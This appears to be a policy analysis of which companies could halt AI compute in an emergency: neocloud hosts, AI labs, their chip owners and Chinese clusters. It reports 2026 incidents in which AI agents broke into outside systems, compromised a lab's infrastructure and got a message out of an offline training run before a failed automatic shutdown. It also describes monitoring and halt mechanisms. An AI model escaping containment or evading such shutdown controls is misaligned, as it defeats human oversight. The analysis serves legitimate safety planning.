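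CoreWeave's share of world compute is easier to estimate from power than from chips. In Epoch AI's site data, 15.7 GW corresponds to an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, which suggests a world total of about 34 GW. CoreWeave's 1.7 GW is 5 percent of that. The 46 percent is very uncertain, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent, and it will be a little lower if CoreWeave's figure includes power for cooling. Some of the 1.7 GW is outside the United States. CoreWeave has contracted more than 1.3 GW abroad but has not disclosed how much of that is running.

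### Dalton and Denton

At Dalton, CoreWeave has 12,750 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 32,000 H100e, in a building that belongs to Core Scientific. OpenAI is listed as the user in the site data, but that entry is marked as speculative. CoreWeave also had about 130,000 H100e in March 2026 at a site Core Scientific hosts in Denton, Texas, for which no user is listed. Core Scientific has contracted to supply about 260 MW of critical IT load there.

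CoreWeave can stop the chips at either site on its own, but its contracts are the main obstacle. A service agreement between CoreWeave and Meta, for example, comes with an acceptable use policy, a maintenance and notification policy, and service-level objectives. Cloud contracts generally let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the rules or threatens security, and take machines down for maintenance after giving notice. Neither provision clearly covers stopping every customer at once because of a danger elsewhere.

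Core Scientific can probably stop the chips too, but only by cutting power or cooling. In March 2026 it told a federal court that CoreWeave had placed the equipment in its facilities and that it merely allowed CoreWeave to use the space, according to Bloomberg Government's *Core Scientific Points to CoreWeave in Patent Suit (Correct)* (2026). Core Scientific had reason to play down its role because it was trying to pass on liability in a patent case. But the description fits colocation, in which the host usually can't log in to the tenant's servers.

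The host also has the clearest duty to keep the power on, since reliable power is most of what its tenant pays for. If OpenAI is the user at Dalton, it can stop only its own jobs there, and the local utility can cut only the grid supply.

If CoreWeave agrees to halt, one telephone call to it covers both sites and all its others. If CoreWeave refuses, a call to Core Scientific could stop at most 485 MW, a little over a quarter of CoreWeave's active power. Stopping the rest would require calls to Galaxy, Applied Digital and every other landlord, plus another way to stop any buildings that CoreWeave runs itself.

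CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific in 2025, which would have made the chip owner and its host a single actor, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal on October 30. Core Scientific then gained AMD as a second big customer. According to The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*, 152 MW of the new capacity will go to neoclouds instead of to AMD directly, and some of it will be at Dalton. Once those chips arrive, Dalton will probably have at least two chip owners, and Core Scientific will be the only company on site able to stop both owners' chips.

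That may not be true of every site it owns. AMD is taking about 380 MW at three other sites under a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent. A tenant on those terms may run the power and cooling itself. If so, the landlord may have no staff there who can cut the power, and the person to call would work for AMD or its contractor.

### Lake Mariner

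The lease chain at Lake Mariner, in western New York, includes four companies but fewer separate actors. According to a contract filed by TeraWulf, a landholder called Somerset leases about 43.5 acres to TeraWulf Brookings, which subleases them to Akela Data. Akela then leases a data center to Fluidstack. Brookings and Akela are both part of TeraWulf, so they count as one actor. Somerset supplies the land and has no obvious part in running the computers.

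Fluidstack rents more than rack space from TeraWulf. When TeraWulf announced the first two leases in August 2025, it described the premises as including all structures, equipment, facilities and fixtures, which presumably covers much of the electrical and cooling plant. TeraWulf may still operate the plant for Fluidstack, in which case its staff could switch it off. But being the landlord doesn't by itself give TeraWulf the right to enter and shut it off.

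Leases usually promise a tenant "quiet enjoyment", which means using the property without interference from the landlord. Data center leases often also promise near-constant power, with reduced rent after an outage. They tend to allow exceptions for legal orders and for danger to people or property. The danger exception would clearly cover a fire in the building, but it might not cover an AI system misbehaving on chips that are working normally. A planner would want lawyers to settle that beforehand.

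The rent figures lag behind the arrival of chips. TeraWulf collected rent on 102 MW in the third quarter, but by early November, according to Griffin, its tenant had also switched on equipment in two of the four halls in the next building. If the halls are equal in size, the total was about 186 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 293,000 H100e at the end of October is then about 1,600 H100e per megawatt, a little below the ratio at Google's Pryor site, so the two sources are reasonably consistent.

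Besides Anthropic, Epoch AI listed G42 as a user in mid-2026. G42 may also be an owner there, through Core42's 72,000 H100e.

| Party | What it could stop alone | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | The whole campus, if its staff run the power and cooling | Its duties to tenants |
| Fluidstack | The servers it runs for Anthropic | Its contract with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Its own jobs, or all the chips it uses there if it owns them | Fluidstack could reuse the chips if it owns them |
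| G42 | Its own jobs, or about 72,000 H100e if it owns them | The decision may rest with a parent company in Abu Dhabi |
| Power supplier | The grid connection | Backup power on site |

At best, one call to TeraWulf would be enough. Going through the chip owners instead could take two calls, one to Fluidstack or Anthropic and one to G42. The table names five actors in all, and Google would probably be a sixth because it has guaranteed much of Fluidstack's rent.

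### Adding hosts to the total

Eight or nine companies own the chips at American sites above 100,000 H100e. Counting the companies that host those chips adds Core Scientific at Denton, TeraWulf at Lake Mariner and QTS at Richmond, for a total of 11 or 12. If Crusoe runs the Abilene buildings for Oracle, the total is 12 or 13. It is probably higher still, since Meta's Prometheus also uses space in facilities that other companies run.

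The same thing happens with a halt on 80 percent of American-owned compute, which took five to seven owners. The list of seven includes CoreWeave. Adding only the three CoreWeave landlords in the table (Core Scientific, Galaxy and Applied Digital) raises the count to ten, but the smallest number that must agree is still seven.

Whether the extra companies make a halt harder depends on whether the host's consent is necessary or merely useful. Suppose five neoclouds each keep their chips in a different host's building, and each of the ten companies has a 90 percent chance of acting within an hour, independently of the others.

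| What it takes to stop each cluster | Chance that all five stop within the hour |
|---|---|
| The owner must act | 0.9⁵ = 59 percent |
| The owner and the host must both act | 0.9¹⁰ = 35 percent |
| Either the owner or the host must act | (1 − 0.1²)⁵ = 95 percent |

The 90 percent is invented, and the last row is too optimistic because an owner and its landlord may hesitate for the same reason. Still, the gap between 35 and 95 percent is large, so it makes sense to keep hosts' numbers on the list but not to wait for their permission.

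### The companies behind the companies

A few much larger firms financially back many of these small ones. Google, the clearest case, guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack has leased more than 360 MW, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*.

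Google also signed a "recognition agreement", available on Law Insider, with Cipher as landlord and Fluidstack as tenant for a site in Colorado City, Texas. Agreements with that name usually let a third party keep a lease in force if the tenant fails. At a planned campus in Kentucky, Anthropic will rent directly from TeraWulf rather than through Fluidstack. If Anthropic defaults after that lease begins, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the project's debt.

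Microsoft is a customer of the neoclouds. Epoch AI lists it as the user of CoreWeave's chips at Helios, and Globaia's copy lists it as the likely user of Nebius's chips in New Jersey. AMD has agreed to support the credit of the neoclouds that will rent from Core Scientific.

CoreWeave increasingly relies on its customers to lend it money. It expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, and it owes $46.9 billion to lenders. Its chief executive expects most of the capital it needs in 2027 to come from customers and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

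None of this gives Google, Nvidia or a bank the power to shut down a data center. A guarantor or lender gets extra rights only after a default, and using them takes far longer than the hours available in an emergency. TeraWulf, Cipher and Fluidstack therefore shouldn't be counted as one actor under Google. Google could, however, quickly assure a worried landlord that the rent will still be paid.

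### Little coverage, but possibly a lot of time

If a halt is judged only by how much compute it covers, most neoclouds and converted miners can wait. CoreWeave would add about 5 percentage points to the hyperscalers' 71 percent. Lake Mariner's 293,000 H100e is about 1.5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's. Denton is well under 1 percent. A planner who has one hour and can make ten telephone calls should call a host only if an owner has already refused.

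The counterargument is that work could move to neoclouds when the big clouds stop. Neoclouds rent chips at short notice, and some of their contracts are short. CoreWeave's managers reported raising prices by about 25 percent in July 2026 and by another 10 percent later in the quarter, a sign that its chips were already scarce. Customers cut off from Google or Microsoft would push prices up further. No one can install many new chips in a few days, so the number still running wouldn't grow. But those chips would go to whoever was most desperate to keep working, which could include the lab or system the halt was meant to stop.

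This is a moderate worry for a halt on all frontier training, because most neocloud sites are small. It is more serious if a model has escaped its developer's control and can run on modest hardware, because a few percent of the world's chips is then plenty to run it.

These companies may also be slower to agree to a halt. Google can absorb a day without cloud revenue, but CoreWeave is under more financial strain. It paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, more than twice its adjusted operating income, and some of its bonds have recently yielded over 16 percent. Its managers would have good reason to ask for a legal order or a promise of compensation before switching anything off. A smaller firm might spend the first hour finding someone with the authority to decide.

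The sums are small by government standards. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion comes to about $40 million a day. Core Scientific's colocation revenue and TeraWulf's AI rents together come to about $3 million a day. But a host that cut the power against its tenant's wishes might also have to cover the tenant's losses, so a promise to replace only the rent probably wouldn't persuade it.

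## Would it be enough to call the AI labs that use the chips?

Calling the labs would stop most work on frontier models, but it would probably leave more than half of the world's working AI chips running. Five American labs used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 30 percent of what chip makers had sold worldwide. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent. Five calls could be enough if the danger comes from one lab's models, but far too few if a model has escaped and could run on anyone's chips.

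### How much compute the labs use

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They count the chips each lab uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns them.

| Lab | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and an estimate of the lab's share |
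| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its two Colossus sites |

OpenAI is the only lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years, and it reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity to 1.74 million H100 equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's fleet grew with the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, which uses the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and the rental prices at the time, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

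The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. An OpenAI memo to investors estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, but OpenAI is not a neutral source. Epoch AI multiplies roughly that power by 865 H100e per megawatt. The ratio is low because about half of Anthropic's capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its power, according to the memo, was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the period could explain the gap, but the power estimate could also be too high.

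For Google DeepMind, the calculation starts with the parent company:

DeepMind's compute comes to about 1.58 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Google's chips total 4.98 million H100e, 69% of that is already running, and DeepMind's share of the running chips is 46% (4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million).

The last factor involves a lot of guesswork. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for about 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall. Using a similar approach, it attributes about half of Meta's running chips to the company's AI lab. Meta uses most of the rest to select the posts and advertisements its users see.

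The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. The estimates don't overlap, because Epoch AI's count for DeepMind leaves out chips that Google rents to others. If the errors are independent, the total is probably between 5 and 7.5 million.

The 30 percent figure slightly understates the labs' share because it compares the chips they were operating with all chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The five labs' share of operating chips is 38 percent if the total was 16 million and 51 percent if it was 12 million, though Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half. This share is the better measure for a halt within hours. It has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the rest of the industry.

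The other chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are also used for work on images, video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

### Who rents from whom

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. The other three labs belong to companies that own large numbers of chips, though two of those companies also rent compute.

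| Lab | Whose chips it uses | Owners involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with newer contracts at Google and Amazon | 5 |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceXAI and CoreWeave | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Google, which also rents some capacity from SpaceXAI | 1 or 2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with contracts at Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Up to 5 |
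| SpaceXAI | Its own | 1 |

If OpenAI agrees to stop, it can end its jobs on all five owners' chips without any action by the owners. If it refuses, all five owners have to cut it off, because it could keep running jobs on the chips of any owner that didn't. Cutting off Anthropic would take at least four owners, or five if Fluidstack turns out to own the chips at Lake Mariner.

Some of these owners matter much more than others. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. Amazon had about 200,000 more in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used. Amazon alone could therefore have stopped between 40 and 56 percent of Anthropic's compute.

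SpaceXAI is unusual because it trains its own models and also rents chips to competitors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If a planner asked SpaceXAI to stop training its own models and it agreed, Colossus 1 would keep running because the work there is Anthropic's. If SpaceXAI agreed to stop all its chips, both companies' work would halt at both sites. Anthropic might reasonably worry that a competitor would agree to that too quickly.

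Eight companies own the chips in the table: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and Nebius. A halt on 80 percent of American-owned compute would probably have to reach the first seven. Adding the five labs to those seven brings the total to nine, because only OpenAI and Anthropic are new. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab count under their parents, and SpaceXAI is already on the list as an owner.

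Google and Meta are both AI labs and chip owners, so the caller only has to decide what to ask them to stop. If Google had stopped only DeepMind's work at the end of 2025, about 1.6 million of its roughly 3.4 million running H100e would have fallen idle. Google might well agree to that more readily than to a full stop, which would also cut off its cloud customers.

### When five calls are enough

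One call is enough to halt a system that is still on chips its developer controls, and five calls would cover most of a halt on frontier training in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use for it, so a careful planner would call them too. Someone else could use the chips that the labs leave idle, but this is less of a problem at first because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts, which should keep its idle chips reserved for it. A cloud company could still try to resell the time, so planners should also tell the chips' owners about the halt, even if nobody asks them to switch anything off.

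Stopping people from using a lab's models is harder than stopping the lab's own jobs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI may have no operational control over those servers. Epoch AI's high estimate puts this capacity at about a quarter of OpenAI's own, or some 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is more than all of Colossus 1. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026. To stop every copy of an OpenAI model, a planner would also have to call Microsoft and probably Amazon, which offers OpenAI's models too.

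Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Epoch AI estimates took up about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 under a government order, so that case is weak evidence of how cloud companies would respond to a lab's request without one.

The labs can't shut down a model that has copied itself to other people's servers, though they can still explain what it is, how much hardware it needs and perhaps how to recognize it.

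### What OpenAI stopped by itself

OpenAI's pauses of its own work in 2026 provide some evidence about what one lab can do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the slow restart, in which staff examined each type of job separately. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, had still not restarted.

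The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be working offline got a message out to a public chatbot during a training task. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and staff took roughly two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

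That was slow by OpenAI's own standards. Under the procedure it announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that if they can't, they must pause the run immediately. That rule seems to have covered the September run. If so, staff took about five times as long as it allows.

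OpenAI first ended the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The wording suggests that the wider pause may have started after the 20th, and the public announcement came only on the 25th or 26th.

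| | September 20 to October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and their use with tools |
| Outside the stated scope | Less capable models, and inference without tools |
| Not required | Any action by Microsoft, Oracle or another chip owner |

OpenAI's customer services presumably kept running during the September pause. In 2025 the company divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, so even a complete stop to research would have freed only about 870,000 H100e at the end of that year, or 4 percent of the world's stock. The pause covered only part of the research, and the chips remained available for other jobs. OpenAI wanted to halt only certain work, and the pause did that, but it is not a precedent for a planner who needs the chips themselves to stop running.

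The pause shows that a lab can decide on its own to stop its most advanced training for 11 days. But the lab also kept control over when to restart. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A government that wanted a longer halt would need another way to keep the training jobs from running.

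Control Room, OpenAI's central halt system, makes the last step much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company contains models between training and release. Citing it, 日本時事新聞 reports that the halt works in the software that serves the models, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. That matters in an emergency because a research group may be running many different programs, some written in a hurry. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI is also extending the system from frontier research to its other research.

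Control Room's 35-second limit starts only when someone decides to stop a job, and in September almost all the delay came before that point. If detection and the first response took as long as they did then, someone who decided immediately could now have the job stopped in under 20 minutes. OpenAI also says the work now stops automatically when monitors find that a model in training has reached the internet. If that works reliably, the remaining delay is mostly the time it takes to detect the problem.

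Comparable figures for the other labs would be useful. Anthropic runs its jobs on several kinds of chips at several cloud companies, so a system for halting them all centrally may be harder to build.

### Whom to call first

One reason to call the lab first is that it knows which jobs matter. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning and actions, which it estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A cloud company that rents out servers usually can't see any of this. It may know that a customer is using 50,000 chips heavily, but not whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering routine questions. The lab can also stop one job while its safety staff keep working and its monitoring tools and customer services stay online.

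If chip owners are willing to stop everything a lab does, they need to know only who the customer is. Oracle, for example, could suspend OpenAI's account and leave its other customers alone. This would be crude, because it would also halt harmless work and perhaps the tools OpenAI was using to investigate.

A lab might fail to act because it disagrees that there is an emergency, fears that its competitors will keep going, or doesn't know that the system is its own, as happened for four days in July. In the worst case, the system has got into the computers the lab would use to stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure during the July incident. OpenAI says Control Room is built to keep working when other systems fail, but it seems unwise to rely only on a switch inside infrastructure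 that may be under attack. A chip owner with its own staff and administrator accounts can act from outside that infrastructure.

If a system at OpenAI or Anthropic is dangerous, it makes sense to call the lab and warn its chip owners at the same time. The owners can prepare to suspend the lab's account and do so if the lab has not stopped the job by an agreed deadline. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a starting point for that deadline, though half an hour is a long time if a model is copying itself. Agreeing on the deadline in advance would also mean that five cloud companies don't each have to judge the danger themselves.

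For most of their compute, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have no separate provider that could shut down the servers as a backup. The company that runs the models also owns the chips and controls the servers, so if it can't or won't shut the servers down, the remaining physical option is to cut off the electricity. Meta is in the same position, except for the compute it rents. OpenAI and Anthropic will be too for any chips they buy and run themselves.

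## Which companies own China's large AI clusters?

Public evidence links only about a fifth to a third of China's AI compute to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, the obvious private owners to contact in a halt. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) within its borders, not much more than SpaceXAI now has at Colossus 2. Only one known Chinese site exceeds 100,000 H100e, and its owner is uncertain.

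Four of the five are internet companies. ByteDance owns TikTok, Alibaba runs online shops and a large cloud business, Tencent makes games and the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu runs a search engine. Huawei, the fifth, makes telecom equipment and designs the Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's.

### How much AI compute is in China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the chips that reached Chinese users by every route.

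| How Chinese users got the chips | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Almost half of the legally bought compute comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, each equivalent to 0.15 H100e. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic compute. The estimates for smuggled and rented compute are much less reliable because they come from Monte Carlo models based on little evidence. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of a single case, in which US prosecutors charged people linked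 to the server maker Supermicro with diverting chips to China.

A count of actors in China should leave out rented chips, which are in other countries and mostly belong to someone else. The largest uncertainty among these is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs and ByteDance uses. A planner would reach that cluster through Oracle, which is already on the American list, or by asking ByteDance to end its jobs. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's medians add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Adding the low ends of all the ranges gives 1.1 million, and adding the high ends gives 3.0 million.

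Epoch AI gets nearly the same total as ChinaTalk with a different mix. It credits Chinese companies with 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excluding smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and implies about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, for roughly 1.9 million in all. These totals are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took most of its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offers a more independent check, using customs records to put China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10 percent, including chips made in China. Ten percent of the 20.2 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 2.0 million.

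China's stock has grown since then. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put sales of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best-selling recent chip, at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. ChinaTalk had counted 650,000, so the difference adds about 200,000 H100e. Legal imports have added little. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

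*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the density of CoreWeave's sites (800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt), that would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e, two to three times Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute at the end of 2025. If so, China now has around 3 million H100e in total. Much of the evidence for the 1.5 gigawatts is private, so the total of 1.8 million H100e remains the better-documented base for calculating shares, but those shares are probably too high for today.

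### Why the official totals are not comparable

Chinese officials publish compute totals in FLOPS, or calculations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaFLOPS, so it equals roughly 800,000 H100s. If it were for 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast, it would equal only about 400,000.

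Other official numbers are harder to convert. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country, but half as many if the speaker meant 8-bit. The market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaFLOPS for the same date. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites an official 2025 target of 300 exaFLOPS at 32-bit precision. AI chips slow down by very different amounts at 32 bits, so no single factor converts that target into H100e. It is also unclear whether officials count smuggled chips or idle chips in data centers.

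### The largest documented sites

Epoch AI has published estimates for these three large Chinese sites.

| Site | Host | Chip owner | H100e | IT power | Chips assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | VNET | ByteDance, "speculative" | 123,000 | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Huawei, no caveat | 81,000 | 170 MW | Mostly Ascend 910C |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Apparently Alibaba | Alibaba, no caveat | 32,000 | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 |

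VNET, an independent data center company, hosts the Ulanqab campus, but almost everything else about the site is inferred. VNET has described the campus as oriented to large language models and said that it handles training-related requests. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as both chip owner and user, but marks both as "speculative". Epoch AI estimates that four buildings came into use between July and December 2025, assuming that each took three months to fit out after its structure looked complete from above.

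The evidence for Horinger is better. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and found four buildings with enough cooling for AI servers. They concluded that three of the four were in use, after water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred, colored fan blades showed that some of the equipment was running. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site grew from 19,000 H100e to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August.

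The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90 percent range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Huawei probably serves many customers from Horinger, so calling Huawei would be more useful than calling any one of them.

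The compute estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site depends heavily on which chips it is assumed to hold. The site has almost exactly the same power as Horinger but, on Epoch AI's figures, two-fifths of the compute. Epoch AI's estimate for the same buildings fell from about 130,000 H100e earlier in 2026 to 32,000 in *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated in July. A new assumption about the chips would explain most of the drop, because 169 megawatts of H100s would come to about 117,000 H100e. The earlier estimate put Alibaba among the owners of frontier-scale sites, but it now barely passes 30,000 H100e.

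The lower figure may also understate Zhangbei's importance. At 0.15 H100e per H20, 32,000 H100e is equivalent to more than 200,000 H20s. The H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth for its computing speed, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference. A halt on training could reasonably leave Zhangbei until later, but a halt on inference should give it much higher priority.

### Owners above 100,000 and 30,000 H100e

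On current estimates, only one Chinese owner has more than 100,000 H100e at a single site. That owner, at Ulanqab, may or may not be ByteDance. Huawei and Alibaba are the only others above 30,000. The United States has eight or nine owners above 100,000, including six above 500,000, and no known Chinese site is close to 500,000.

The count above 100,000 could easily be zero or two. Dividing the Ulanqab estimate by 1.5, Epoch AI's usual margin of error, gives 82,000. But the top of the range for Horinger is well over 100,000, and a fourth building due to open there in late December would bring the central estimate to 104,000. Huawei also has a campus at Wuhu, in eastern China. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across the main data center regions and found only Ulanqab and Wuhu likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

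Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, only 13 percent of the 1.8 million inside China. If Wuhu has about 100,000, the share rises to 19 percent. The remaining 1.5 million or so would fill at least 18 more sites the size of Horinger, and is probably spread across many more, since few sites are that large. The Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, treats the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

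A threshold of 100,000 H100e may also be too high for a halt on training in China. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) infers from the chips' limited memory that they were similar to Huawei's 910B. In that case the cluster was about 17,000 H100e, and the paper estimates that the final run took around 33 days. The model is weaker than the leading ones, but a planner who called only the owners of the three sites above would have missed Meituan.

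DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI lab, is also below 30,000 H100e for now. Its founder reportedly told investors that the lab had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or some 10,000 H100e. The word "allocation" may mean that someone else owns the chips. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a site of its own, which would make it a much larger actor.

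### What the five companies bought

Because the known sites cover so little, the other way to divide the chips among companies is by purchases. Vendors' sales figures don't show who owns the chips. IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia supplied 55 percent of them and Huawei about 812,000, or 20 percent. SemiAnalysis gives a similar figure for Huawei, 805,000.

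The 20 percent figure is Huawei's share of sales, and most of those chips presumably went to other companies. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and Horinger holds only 7 or 8 percent of that number. IDC also counts every card equally when calculating shares, although an H20 has about a fifth of the computing power of a 910C.

ByteDance probably owns more AI compute than China's other internet companies. It spent 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for H20s totaling 220,000 H100e, or about 12,000 H100e per billion dollars. At that price, ByteDance's spending would buy about 145,000 H100e. But ByteDance had planned to spend up to $7 billion of its 2025 budget on chips outside China, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Plans USD 7 Billion NVIDIA AI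 Chip Purchase in 2025* (2024). If it spent the full $7 billion abroad, the remaining $5 billion would have bought only about 60,000 H100e for use in China.

This excludes its purchases in 2024. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) describes them as H100s and H200s, but export controls barred those chips from China at the time, so most were presumably H20s. Counted as H20s, each company's purchase comes to about 34,000 H100e rather than 230,000.

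Adding both years gives ByteDance between 95,000 and 180,000 H100e inside China. The upper end is slightly too high, because all the H20s in the country come to about 224,000 H100e, and subtracting Tencent's 34,000 and Alibaba's 32,000 at Zhangbei leaves at most 158,000 for ByteDance.

An estimate based on orders would have been more inflated. Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. That is nearly as much as China imported in all the time the chip was on the market, so Nvidia can't have delivered all of those orders before the US government restricted sales in April.

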